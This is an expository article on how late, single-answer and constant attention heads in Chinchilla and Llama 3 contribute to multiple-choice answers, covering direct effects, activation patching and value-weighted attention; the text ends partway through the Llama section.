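# Late, single-answer and constant attention heads in large language models

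## How an attention head adds to a multiple-choice answer

Large language models contain thousands of attention heads, small units that move information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Researchers distinguish late, single-answer and constant heads by where their attention falls when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Late heads attend to the last few tokens of the prompt, single-answer heads to one particular option, and constant heads to the same positions whatever the answer is.

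Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) first sorted heads this way in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, which studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *correct answer features cannot explain multiple choice*, reported similar types in Meta's Llama 3 models and introduced the names late, single-answer and constant. Both studies began by shortlisting the heads that add most to the score of the correct letter.

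It is slightly puzzling that these heads are on such a list. A head that attends to option B on every question does not find the right option that way, and the closing words of the prompt are the same on every question. Whether and how such heads help depends on the exact definitions of "attend" and "add to the score".

### The prompt and the prediction that counts

A short prompt of the kind in question runs as follows.

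```
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
(A) Venus
(B) Mercury
(C) Mars
(D) Earth
Answer: (
```

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Marking uses only the probabilities of A, B, C and D after the last open bracket. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, give this ease of marking as one reason multiple-choice tests are so common. They also point out that the format adds a task, because a model that has settled on Mercury then has to connect Mercury with the symbol B.

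Lieberum and colleagues ended their prompts with an open bracket so that the prediction would concentrate on the bare letter. Without the bracket, a model may spread its probability over several almost identical tokens, such as a letter with and without a space before it. Each label in the list of options is also a separate token, so a head that copies the label B from the list to the end of the prompt has produced the answer.

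### The residual stream, attention and the causal mask

Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which consists of several heads working in parallel, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a network that processes each position separately. Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads in total.

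Every head and every MLP adds its output to a running total at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this total the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but gives later components what earlier ones have added. The vector at a position can therefore hold information about more than the token at that position. By the middle of the model, the stream at the colon after "Answer" may hold a good deal of information about the planets, and a head that attends to the colon can pick that up.

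A head computes its output at the final bracket in a few steps. It multiplies the residual stream at each position by learned matrices to get a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for that position, and it computes a query $q_n$ at the bracket. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for the position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights $a_{n,j}$ that add up to one, and these weights are the head's attention. The head then sums the value vectors in proportion to the weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_O$:

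$$a_{n,j} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_n \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_n = W_O \sum_{j \le n} a_{n,j}\, v_j$$

where $d$ is the length of the key and query vectors. Queries and keys determine where information comes from. Values and the output matrix determine what moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable operations, and for the three head types the separation matters a great deal: a head can have the same attention on two prompts and still add different vectors, because the values at the positions it attends to have changed.

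The sum runs only over positions up to $n$. This restriction, the causal mask, prevents anything computed at a position from depending on later text. In the example, the label B comes before the word "Mercury", so the residual stream at that label can contain information about the question and about Venus, but not about the content of option B. At the newline after "Mercury", it can also contain information about Mercury, but not about Mars or Earth. Lieberum and colleagues mention label D as an exception among the labels. The model has processed the first three options by then, so the position of D could in principle hold the answer, with D itself following by elimination if none of the others fits. Only the last few tokens come after the question and all the options. If a prompt gives the options before the question, even the option texts come too early to carry information about the question,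 and the main argument of the Llama study rests on that fact.

### From the residual stream to the letter scores

At the last position, the model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives one raw score per token, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Chinchilla and the Llama models use a normalisation called RMSNorm. It divides the vector by its root mean square (RMS), the square root of the average squared entry, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. One can absorb these gains into $W_U$ beforehand.

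Since the residual stream is a sum and matrix multiplication distributes over sums, the logits are a sum as well:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \,\frac{1}{\text{RMS}} \left[\, x + \sum_{\ell} \Big( m_\ell + \sum_{i} h_\ell^{\,i} \Big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the bracket, $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $h_\ell^{\,i}$ the output of head $i$ in that layer, all at the final position. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the same decomposition for transformers in general. We can use it to calculate how much a given head added to the score of B.

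The answer depends on treating the RMS as a fixed number, although every component also contributes to it. Lieberum and colleagues argue that this approximation is mostly harmless because the last few layers dominate the final RMS, so replacing any one component changes it little. They warn that this may not hold for components in those last layers.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the error in GPT-2 Small, a far smaller and older model that uses LayerNorm, a close relative of RMSNorm. On 1,000 text sequences, they compared each head's fixed-norm figure with its true direct effect, which they calculated by subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and normalising again. The two differed on average by about 49% of the size of the true effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%). In a copy of the model that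 they had retrained to work without LayerNorm, the difference was zero.

An error half the size of the effect is substantial, and the head rankings for Chinchilla rely on the same approximation. However, the figure does not apply directly to those rankings. The error arises because removing a head rescales everything else in the residual stream. If this rescaling shifts the logits of all four letters equally, it cancels out when the letters are compared. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits on ordinary text, so their result is a reason to distrust fine distinctions in a ranking of heads, but it does not establish how large the error is when comparing A, B, C and D.

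### Direct effect and net direct effect

Let $f(p)$ be the vector that a head or MLP adds at the final position on prompt $p$. Its direct effect on the logits is

$$\Delta(p) = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}_p}\, W_U\, f(p)$$

This is a list with one number for every token in the vocabulary. A single run of the model produces this list for every component. Other authors call the same quantity direct logit attribution.

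The raw number for B tells little by itself. Softmax ignores any constant that one adds to all the logits, so a head that raises every logit by 2 changes no probability at all. The effect needs a baseline, and Lieberum and colleagues weigh two. With the mean over the whole vocabulary as the baseline, a head also gets credit for separating the letters from all other tokens, that is, for making the model answer with some letter. With the mean over A, B, C and D, a head that raises all four equally scores zero, even though it may do useful work in limiting the answer to those four. They chose the four-letter baseline, because they wanted to know how the model picks among the letters. The net direct effect is then

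$$\Delta_{\text{net}}(p) = \Delta_{c}(p) - \tfrac{1}{4}\big[\Delta_A(p) + \Delta_B(p) + \Delta_C(p) + \Delta_D(p)\big]$$

where $c$ is the correct letter.

This example shows the calculation with invented numbers, including the rows of $W_U$. Suppose the residual stream has only two dimensions, a head adds the vector (3, 1) at the final bracket, and the RMS is 2.

| Letter | Row of $W_U$ | Row times (3, 1) | Direct effect (divided by 2) | Minus the mean of 0.75 |
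|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.2, 0.4) | 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| B | (1.0, 0.6) | 3.6 | 1.8 | 1.05 |
| C | (0.4, 0.0) | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.15 |
| D | (0.0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.65 |

The correct letter is B, so the head's net direct effect on this prompt is 1.05. Its direct effect on B is 1.3 higher than its effect on A, which multiplies the odds of B against A by $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7.

Now suppose the same head adds the vector (3, 1) on every prompt. It still scores 1.05 when B is correct, but it scores −0.25 when A is correct, −0.15 when C is correct and −0.65 when D is correct. If each letter is correct equally often and the RMS stays the same, the head's average score is zero. This holds for any fixed vector, because the four scores always sum to zero.

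Lieberum and colleagues rank components by their average net direct effect over 128 randomly drawn prompts. A random draw is only roughly balanced between the letters, and the RMS varies a little from prompt to prompt, but a head with a large positive average must still, as a rule, add something that varies with the correct answer. So if a single-answer or constant head rightly ranks high, its output usually varies between prompts, even though its attention may be the same on all of them.

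### Why researchers weight attention by the value vectors

Attention weights can be misleading evidence of where a head gets its information. Because the weights add up to one, the head must give weight to some tokens even when no key matches the query well. Elhage and colleagues observe that heads sometimes use certain tokens with small value vectors as a default or resting position in that case. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and it is often the first token of the text.

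Value-weighted attention corrects for this by multiplying the attention at a position by the length of the value vector there:

$$\text{value-weighted attention at } j = a_{n,j}\,\lVert v_j \rVert$$

Suppose a head gives attention of 0.9 to the first token of the prompt and 0.1 to the label B (these numbers are also invented). Judged by attention alone, it is a first-token head. But suppose the value vector has length 0.1 at the first token and 4 at the label B. Multiplying attention by length gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the first token and 0.1 × 4 = 0.40 for the label, so most of what the head moves comes from B. If this pattern holds whichever option is correct, the head is a single-answer head.

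The measure accounts for the length of a value vector but ignores its direction. It also leaves out the output matrix, which may shrink a long vector to almost nothing or turn it into a direction that doesn't affect the letters' logits. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant that measures the length after the output matrix. They also describe a stricter calculation of each position's contribution to the logits, $a_{n,j}\, W_U W_O v_j$ (up to the normalisation). These contributions add up to the head's direct effect, so unlike the value-weighted figure alone, they would show whether the 0.40 from label B favours B, another letter or none of them.

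The Chinchilla and Llama studies both sort heads by value-weighted attention averaged over many prompts, so a head that attends strongly to label B on half the prompts and not at all on the other half can have the same average as one that attends to it moderately on every prompt.

### Activation patching and the total effect

A head's direct effect excludes its effects through other components. A head in layer 24 of Chinchilla adds its output to a stream that feeds 56 later layers, which may change their queries, keys and values. Researchers measure this indirect influence by intervening in the computation, most often with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts and save one component's output from the first run. In the second run, they replace that component's output with the saved one and let the rest of the model run as usual.

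Suppose the second run is on the planet prompt, where B is correct, and the saved output comes from a question whose answer is D. If the swap raises the logit of D relative to the other letters, the component carries information about which option is correct. Lieberum and colleagues used swaps of this kind. The direct-effect formula compares a head with one that adds nothing, whereas a swap compares the head's outputs on two prompts. A head that adds the same vector on both prompts therefore has no effect in a swap, even if its direct effect is large.

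The change in the output after such a swap is the component's total effect. It includes the component's direct contribution to the logits and its indirect effect through later heads and MLPs. To isolate the direct contribution, one replaces the component's output only in the final sum and leaves the inputs of all later components unchanged.

The direct and total effects can differ in either direction. A swap might add 1.0 to the score of D directly while a later MLP responds by subtracting 0.7, for a total of 0.3 (these figures are also invented). A head can also add almost nothing to the logits directly and still have a large total effect. Lieberum and colleagues give the example of head 18 in layer 24 of Chinchilla, which gathers information from the text of the correct option that other heads use to attend to the right label. A shortlist based on direct effect alone would tend to miss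 such a head, and could include one whose contribution later components cancel. However, direct effects take less compute to measure, since total effects require a separate run for every component and every pair of prompts.

Patching results also depend on the direction of the swap. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying an activation from a run with the wanted behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation is necessary to maintain it. The two tests can give different results for the same component. The activation of a component near the end of a chain already reflects the output of earlier components, so restoring it alone can bring back the right answer and make the earlier components appear dispensable. Lieberum and colleagues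 used the restoring direction and acknowledge that it finds a cross-section of the relevant components rather than the full set.

A small total effect is also ambiguous, because later components sometimes compensate for a change in an earlier one. This self-repair, which Ferrando and colleagues discuss, may make the measured effect understate what the component does in a normal run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists further hazards, including that a swap can create internal states the model would never reach by itself. It recommends combining patching with other tests, such as removing the component altogether and repeating the experiment on prompts not used to form the hypothesis.

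### The head types on the example prompt

A late head gives most of its value-weighted attention from the final bracket of the planet prompt to the tokens of "Answer: (", so "late" refers to position in the text, not to a layer. A single-answer head gives most of this attention to one label, such as C, even when another option is correct. A constant head attends to the same positions in the same proportions whichever option is correct, for instance to all four labels evenly, which is how *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term. A correct-label head attends to whichever label is correct, which is B on this prompt.

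## Attention patterns in Chinchilla 70B: the first classification

Lieberum and colleagues came across late, single-answer and constant heads while testing whether circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour to particular heads and MLPs, would still work on a large model. Earlier studies had dealt with models such as the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and Chinchilla is about 600 times that size. The researchers shortlisted the components that turn knowledge of the right answer into the right letter, then concentrated on the heads that attend to the correct label. They studied the other head types on the shortlist much less.

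### A task that only the largest Chinchilla model could do

The questions came from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high school biology to professional accounting. Lieberum and colleagues tested Chinchilla models of three sizes, scoring each model once on the letter of the correct option and once on its text. Guessing would give 25%. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 25% on letters and 27% on texts, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 26% and 32%, and the 70-billion-parameter model scored 68% and 65%. So the 7-billion-parameter model had some of the relevant knowledge but could not connect it with a letter.

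A second test required no factual knowledge. The prompt asked, for example, which option corresponds to "concent", and the options were four word fragments, one of which was "concent". Only the largest model beat chance. The smaller models' loss (the average negative log probability of the correct letter) matched that of a blind guess among four letters, which is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. They had learned to answer with A, B, C or D but could not tell which was correct. The paper suggests that the skill may appear only in the largest model because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is especially hard for a neural network.

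This limits what we can learn from the study about model size. A model that can't pick the correct letter is unlikely to have heads that reliably raise its logit, so the smaller Chinchilla models could not serve as a comparison.

The circuit analysis, and therefore the classification, covers only six MMLU topics on which the largest model does particularly well, because the mechanism was expected to be easier to see there. Each prompt opened with a sentence about a highly knowledgeable AI that answers multiple-choice questions on the topic. The prompts contained no worked examples, whereas the MMLU scores above come from prompts with five.

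### From 5,200 components to 45

Chinchilla has 5,200 components that contribute at the final position: 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs, one per layer. Lieberum and colleagues ranked them by average net direct effect and found that a few had moderately large scores and a long tail had small ones. The top 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs), less than 1% of the total, supplied 80% of the summed positive effect. The sum leaves out components whose direct effect is consistently negative, so the 80% is a share of the positive contributions to the correct letter, not of the final gap between that letter and the others.

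The researchers then tested the 45 components together with activation patching, replacing all their outputs at once with those from a second prompt that had a different answer. They used 128 prompts for each correct letter. The swap recovered most of the accuracy and most of the loss, measured against the second prompt's answer, so the 45 components together carry enough information to determine the answer on these questions.

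However, a few strong heads could produce that result while the rest of the list added little. When only the attention patterns of the correct-label heads were transferred, the model recovered less than it did with all 45 components, so something else on the list probably matters too. We can't tell from this comparison whether it is the late heads, the single-answer heads, the constant heads or the MLPs. The narrower swap also left the correct-label heads' values unchanged, which could explain some of the difference.

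Most of the MLPs on the list specialise in one or two answer letters. They contribute strongly when one of those letters is correct, and contribute little or even do harm when the answer is another letter. For example, an MLP might add a lot to C when C is correct and almost nothing useful on any other prompt. Specialisation by letter is therefore not limited to attention heads, though the single-answer heads discussed later also show it.

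### Four groups and three leftover heads

To sort the 32 heads, Lieberum and colleagues plotted each one's value-weighted attention from the final bracket. The plots cover the opening sentence, the four labels and the last few tokens. A column called "other" shows only the largest single value among all remaining positions. They then grouped the heads by eye into the categories they "found most sensible". The counts below are the numbers of heads plotted under each heading.

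| Type | Name in the Chinchilla study | Heads | Main target of attention | Contribution the authors suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-label | Correct letter | 6 | Label of the correct option | Copies the label to the output |
| Single-answer | Single letter | 9 | One fixed label | Possibly useful in combination |
| Constant | Uniform | 3 | All four labels, roughly equally | None given |
| Late | Amplification | 11 | Last few tokens | Strengthens or collects information already there |
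| Miscellaneous | Misc | 3 | Varies | A possible counting rule for one head |

Late, single-answer and constant heads make up 23 of the 32 heads on the shortlist. The name "constant" also comes from this paper, where the third group is called "uniform" in the text but "Constant head" in the caption of its example plot.

They warn that the boundaries between the groups are not sharp. A head that attends mostly to B, but somewhat more when B is correct, could reasonably be classified as single-answer or correct-label. They give no numerical cut-offs, so another researcher with the same plots might get different counts.

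The "other" column can also hide attention spread over many tokens. If a head gives value-weighted attention of 0.02 to each of 20 tokens in the text of an option, the total is 0.40, but the column shows 0.02. The paper reports that only two heads, L24 H18 (head 18 in layer 24) and L28 H23, attended meaningfully to positions other than those plotted. This is good evidence against strong attention to any one content token, but weaker evidence against attention spread thinly over many.

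Of the three miscellaneous heads, one attends to the label after the correct one, for example to C when B is correct. If it copied the label it attends to, it would favour the wrong letter and score badly. It presumably adds something that favours the preceding letter, and it must do something else when D is correct, since no label follows D. For L30 H45, one of the three, the paper suggests a counting rule in which attention to a label grows with the number of wrong options before it and drops to zero after the correct option. The paper presents this as a plausible interpretation of the head's attention plot and does not test it.

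### Correct-label heads and the content gatherers

The six correct-label heads have the clearest function, which is to copy the correct label to the output. One of them, L40 H62, has the largest direct effect of any head in the model. These heads can only work if their queries at the final bracket carry information about which option is correct.

Lieberum and colleagues traced this information with path patching, a narrower form of activation patching that changes what one component passes to another along a single route. For every earlier component, they changed only what its output at the final token contributed to a correct-label head's query, and recorded how the head's attention to the correct and incorrect labels shifted. Six heads had the strongest effects: L19 H51, L24 H18, L26 H20, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56.

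L19 H51, L24 H18 and L26 H20 attend from the final bracket to the last tokens of the correct option's text, which would be the end of "Mercury" on the planet prompt. Sometimes they split their attention between the ends of several options, which the authors interpret as uncertainty about the answer. They call these heads content gatherers. L24 H18, the earlier example of a head whose total effect far exceeds its direct effect, still made the shortlist and had the largest and most consistent influence.

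On the planet prompt, a content gatherer would first bring information from the end of "Mercury" to the final bracket. This would change the query of a correct-label head so that it matches the key at label B. The head would then attend to B and add a vector that raises the logit of B. It remains unclear how the content gatherer finds "Mercury". The paper suggests, as speculation, that its query holds a compressed version of the question, which matches the option that resembles it most.

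The head also needs a value vector at label B that identifies the letter. The researchers found that many MLPs, mostly after layer 15, strengthen the identity of each label at its own position as the text passes through the layers. These MLPs behave the same way whichever option is correct, so the value at label B seems to encode "this is B" much more than "B is the answer". But the researchers measured this through the output matrices of the correct-label heads, and they list as an open question whether single-answer and constant heads get their values from the same process.

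The authors also ruled out another mechanism that they had considered likely beforehand. The model could have copied the label B forward into the text of its option and picked up the letter there. They argue that this can't be happening in Chinchilla because the heads attend to labels instead of option texts. Taken literally, the claim that all of them do so is too strong, since the late heads attend mainly to the end of the prompt. But the argument works for the correct-label heads, which are the ones that most clearly select a letter. (The later Llama 3 study describes heads that attend to the newline after the correct option, where copying of this kind is possible.)

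After subtracting the average query and key, three dimensions capture roughly 65–80% of the remaining variation in the correct-label heads' queries and keys. Attention computed from these three dimensions worked as well as the full version in swaps on ordinary prompts. The keys for A, B, C and D form a tetrahedron in this space, and the queries cluster in the same directions, though less cleanly. With random capital letters as labels, the swaps still recovered between a third and half of the loss, which suggests that the heads use both a label's place in the list and its identity as a letter. With the digits 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla did badly even without any intervention. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong et al., 2026) reports a similar tetrahedron in Llama 3, in the vectors that one mid-layer head adds on four-option questions.

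### Late heads before and after the letter is chosen

The 11 late heads are the largest group, and the explanation for them is the least tested. Lieberum and colleagues named them amplification heads because they suspected that these heads strengthen information already in the residual stream and collect information from the last few tokens into the final one. They suspected this because the heads attend to those tokens and sit in the later layers of the network.

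A late head can rank high without ever attending to an option. Suppose L40 H62 has added a vector favouring B at the final bracket. A head in layer 50 that attends to that bracket reads the altered residual stream and can add a further vector favouring B. On a prompt where D is correct, it attends to the same place but reads a vector favouring D.

A head that attends to the final bracket can amplify information already present at the position where the model makes its prediction. A head that attends to "Answer" or the colon can also collect information that the bracket lacks, since both tokens come after all the options in this format. The attention plots show which of the last tokens a head attends to, but not whether the information at those tokens was already present at the bracket.

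One could test amplification by removing the correct-label heads' outputs and checking whether the late heads' contributions shrink. The authors did not report such a test, and they present the link from correct-label heads to late heads as a belief. According to Sun and colleagues, *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) traces the selection of an answer symbol to attention in the middle layers and distinguishes it from a later amplification of the symbol's probability. This gives some indirect support to the proposed order of events, but it doesn't identify late-attending heads as the amplifiers.

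Three of the six heads that most affect the correct-label heads' queries, L26 H32, L32 H26 and L35 H56, have the same attention pattern, attending mostly to the final two tokens. The paper suggests, again as speculation, that these heads clean up or amplify the information the content gatherers have moved there. The layer order allows this for L32 H26 and L35 H56, which come after all three content gatherers and before L40 H62. L26 H32 cannot use the output of L26 H20, because heads in the same layer work in parallel. It could only amplify what L19 H51 and L24 H18 had added.

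Late heads with the same attention pattern may have two different roles. A late head in layer 35 can help a correct-label head find the right label, and a late head after layer 40 can strengthen the letter that the correct-label head has copied. Ranking heads by direct effect is a poor way to find the first kind, because it works mainly through another head.

### How a single-answer head can rank high

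The single-answer heads are harder to explain. Lieberum and colleagues write that most of them cannot select the correct answer by themselves, because their behaviour does not seem to depend on it. A fixed label other than D cannot contain the answer either. However, nine of these heads are among the 45 components with the largest net direct effects.

A fixed output should not give a head this place, because its score averages zero when the four letters are correct equally often. For example, a head that always adds 1 to the logit of A and nothing to the other letters scores 0.75 when A is correct and −0.25 otherwise.

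Now suppose the head adds 2 when A is correct and 1 otherwise. When A is correct, the net effect is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and in the other cases it is still −0.25. With equally common letters, the average is

$$\frac{1.5 - 3 \times 0.25}{4} \approx 0.19$$

More generally, let $x_A$ be the amount that the head adds to A when A is correct, and $\bar{x}_{\text{other}}$ its average addition to A on the other prompts. The score is then

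$$\frac{3}{16}\left(x_A - \bar{x}_{\text{other}}\right)$$

The score depends only on the difference between how much a head adds when its letter is correct and how much it adds otherwise. A hypothetical head that adds 10 and 9 would get the same score as one that adds 1 and 0.

| Added to the head's letter when it is correct | Added to it otherwise | Average net direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
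| 2 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.19 |

The last row may be the most useful for understanding the Chinchilla result. On an attention plot, a head with values of 10 and 9 would appear to attend to A regardless of the answer. But its score, and therefore its ranking, comes from the small difference between those values, and the large constant part adds nothing. A single-answer head could therefore contribute to the correct answer even if its attention looks fixed.

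Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum, who co-wrote the paper, have described these heads in ways that fit different rows. When Nanda posted the paper on the Alignment Forum in July 2023, he listed an "attend to B if it is correct" head among its odd finds. This corresponds to the third row, with B as the head's letter, because the head adds to B only when B is correct. Lieberum, the first author, wrote in a comment that during parts of the project he had a hunch, based on attention patterns, that some letter-specialised heads were more like "proto-correct-letter-heads". Such a head would fit the second or fourth row, with some preference for its letter on every prompt and a stronger one when the letter is correct.

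These descriptions don't quite agree with each other or with the paper's statement that most single-answer heads seem to behave the same way whatever the answer. Nanda's phrase is a one-line explanation in an informal summary, where he notes that he was not a main contributor to the research. Lieberum says that the team never investigated his hunch and that it "could go either way". Some version of what they describe is more likely, because a head whose output never varies should not score well on a balanced sample.

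The head's output can vary in several ways even if the head always attends mainly to one label. The head may attend more to that label when its option is correct. The value vector at the label may change with the answer, though the causal mask makes this difficult for most labels. Or the useful part of the output may come from the smaller share of attention that goes elsewhere, for instance to the last few tokens, which is where a late head would also get the answer information from. In any of these cases, the head would look single-answer in the average plots.

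### Could an unbalanced sample explain the ranking?

The calculation assumed that each letter is correct equally often, and a random sample of 128 prompts will rarely be that even. If A is correct on a fraction $p$ of the prompts, a head that always adds $k$ to A scores

$$k\,(p - 0.25)$$

If each letter is equally likely to be correct, A should be correct on 32 of the 128 prompts, give or take about 5. If it is correct on 37, $p$ is about 0.29, and a head that always adds 1 to A scores about 0.04. For the head to score 0.19, A would have to be correct on 56 prompts, which is very unlikely by chance.

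But the error grows with the size of the fixed contribution. A head that always adds 5 to A would score about 0.20 on the same 37 prompts. The ranking also takes the highest of 5,200 scores, so it favours components that happened to match the letters in the sample. Some strong single-answer heads could have made the list this way, particularly if the answers in the six topics are unevenly distributed.

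To distinguish a head that helps from one with a fixed output, one can average the head's net direct effect separately over the prompts where A, B, C and D are correct, then add the four averages. The sum is positive for a head that helps. For a head with a fixed output, it is zero apart from small changes in the normalisation, however uneven the sample. Lieberum and colleagues did break down the direct effects by correct letter and found large differences. Differences alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of head, since a head that always adds 1 to A also has a net direct effect of 0.75 when A is correct and −0.25 when another letter is.

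### Several single-answer heads working together

Another possibility is that single-answer heads choose the right letter only as a group. Lieberum and colleagues suggest this in a footnote and leave it for future research.

Four heads, one for each letter, can together have the same effect as one correct-label head that adds 1 to the correct letter. If each of the four adds 1 to its own letter, or 2 when that letter is correct, then when C is correct they add 2 to C and 1 to each other letter. C is ahead by 1, which multiplies its odds against each other letter by about 2.7. Each head has an average net direct effect of 0.1875, so the four total 0.75, the same as the correct-label head. Examined alone, each of the four would look like a head with a strong preference for one letter and a slight sensitivity to the answer.

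Heads with truly fixed outputs could not pick out different letters on different prompts, however many were combined, because a sum of fixed vectors is also fixed. A group of heads can make small variations useful, but those variations must exist in the individual heads' outputs.

The footnote refers to research on attention head superposition, the idea that a model may spread one function over several heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* reports the effect in tiny one-layer models and advises caution about studying a single head in isolation. Those notes were preliminary, as was the later work that Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues describe in *Progress on Attention*. The Chinchilla study did not test whether the nine single-answer heads work together. A first step would be to swap the outputs of all nine heads at once between prompts with different answers, then compare the effect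 with the sum of the effects of swapping each head separately.

### Constant heads and small tilts in attention

The same calculation applies to the three constant heads. A head that attends equally to all four labels and copies them raises all four letters equally and scores zero. Early in the project, Lieberum and colleagues found several components that only steer the model towards the four letters, but this function cannot be why the constant heads are on the list.

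A slight preference for the correct label would be enough. Suppose a head gives attention of 0.28 to the correct label and 0.24 to each of the others, and copies each label with a strength of 4. It adds 1.12 to the correct letter and 0.96 to each wrong one. The mean is 1.00, so the net direct effect is 0.12 on every prompt. The paper describes these heads as attending "roughly" uniformly, and a difference between 0.28 and 0.24 could easily look uniform on a plot. Small differences in the value vectors or a little attention to the last few tokens would have a similar effect.

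They offer no explanation of their own for the constant heads. They conclude that the groups seem to operate independently and that good performance on the benchmark may come from a mixture of general and non-general mechanisms. This establishes only that the constant heads are on the list and that their attention looks even.

### When the total effects disagree

The ranking uses direct effects. To check it, the authors swapped each of the 45 components on its own and measured the total effect, which correlated only loosely with the direct effect. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the authors had no satisfying explanation for this. They thought later parts of the model might reduce logits that are too strong, but they also considered that the difference might be an artefact of mixing activations from two prompts or of treating the normalisation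 as fixed. L30 H26 had a median total effect of zero but a sizeable effect on some prompts.

When B was the correct answer, almost all the components had a negative total effect. Swapping one in from a prompt with the answer B made B less likely relative to the other letters. This is hard to reconcile with the joint swap, in which the same components together recovered most of the performance. The paper suggests self-repair, which it calls backup behaviour, as a possible cause, and Sun and colleagues also warn of such compensation. But compensation that only cancelled the change would bring the effect to zero, so a negative effect requires the later components to overcompensate or something else to go wrong.

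The single-answer and constant heads make up 12 of the 45 components. A head with a truly fixed output has no effect in a swap, so if almost all 45 components have a negative effect when B is correct, most of these 12 probably have outputs that depend on the prompt. This is weak evidence because nobody has explained the negative sign, but it agrees with the calculation above.

The researchers had planned to use total effects to remove false positives from the list, but decided against it because of the wide spread and the results for B. The 32 heads on the list were therefore chosen only for their high direct effects, and some of them may not help much once later components have responded.

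### One model and mostly one task

Lieberum and colleagues give only brief evidence that the groups extend beyond MMLU. They report finding largely the same components on the synthetic matching task, including the same correct-label and late heads. This would be useful support, because the matching task needs no factual knowledge and uses a slightly different format. But they don't show the data, and they don't name the single-answer or constant heads in their description.

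*Answer, Assemble, Ace* acknowledges that studying only one task and one closed-source model is a limitation. Researchers outside Google DeepMind cannot rerun the analysis on Chinchilla, change the sorting rule or check the letter counts in the sample. The paper leaves open whether other models use the same or similar algorithms, and it gives no evidence about what these heads do in ordinary text.

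Sun and colleagues have since found heads in four families of open models (Llama 3, Qwen 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3) that copy the option they attend to. These "decision heads" resemble Chinchilla's correct-label heads, although Sun and colleagues distinguish the two. They searched for heads whose outputs could restore the correct answer after a persuasive passage had led the model to a wrong one. This search would miss a head whose output was the same with and without the persuasive passage, so the results support the view that letter-copying heads recur across models but don't test whether single-answer and constant heads do.

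## Comparing prompt formats, tasks and models in Llama 3

The claim that these head types recur comes mainly from the LessWrong post *“Correct Answer Features” Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*. Its author was testing a different idea, namely that models mark the right option with a correct-answer feature at the end of its text, and sorted the attention heads along the way. They report that "some head types were consistent across model size, base/instruct, domain, and prompt format". (A base model has only learned to continue text, while an instruct model has had further training to follow instructions.)

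The author doesn't specify which head types they mean. In another sentence of the post, they report finding late, single-answer and constant heads in Llama 3, as Lieberum and colleagues had in Chinchilla. Together, the two sentences could mean that all three types recur, but the author never says so outright.

### The same question in two formats

The author gave the models each question in two formats. In the question-first format, the question comes before the options, as in the Chinchilla study. In the options-first format, the planet question would look like this:

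```
A highly knowledgeable and intelligent AI answers multiple-choice questions.
A) Venus
B) Mercury
C) Mars
D) Earth
Which planet is closest to the Sun?
Answer: (
```

Here the causal mask prevents the model from using the question when it processes the options. Both formats have the same opening sentence, labels and final tokens.

Unlike Chinchilla's prompts, the Llama prompts don't name a topic in the opening sentence, and their labels have the form "A)" instead of "(A)". The missing bracket could matter for constant heads. Zheng and colleagues explain that many models contain induction heads, which attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In Chinchilla's prompts, an open bracket comes before every label and before the answer, so an induction head at the final bracket might attend to all four labels on every question and look like a constant head. Lieberum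 and colleagues did not test whether their three constant heads work this way. The Llama prompts have no bracket before the labels, so constant heads that attend to the labels there must use a different mechanism.

### Four tasks and a 90% rule

The study covers seven models: the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and the instruct versions of all but the 1B. The author tested the models on four kinds of question, called domains.

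| Domain | Question | Options |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | A school science question from a public benchmark | Four possible answers |
| Addition | The sum of two numbers from 1 to 9 | The correct sum, and the numbers one below, one above and two above it |
| Vocabulary | A definition | Words from a study list for the TOEFL English test |
| Token-match | "Which option is the word" followed by a word of one token | That word and some distractors |

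In the addition task, the correct sum is always the second-smallest of the four numbers, so a model could find it without reading the question. This would make the task a poor test of the options-first format, but the head analysis does not include the task.

That analysis is limited to combinations of model and domain with at least 90% accuracy in both formats. It covers three: the 70B instruct model on ARC-Easy, the 3B instruct model on vocabulary and the 3B base model on token-match.

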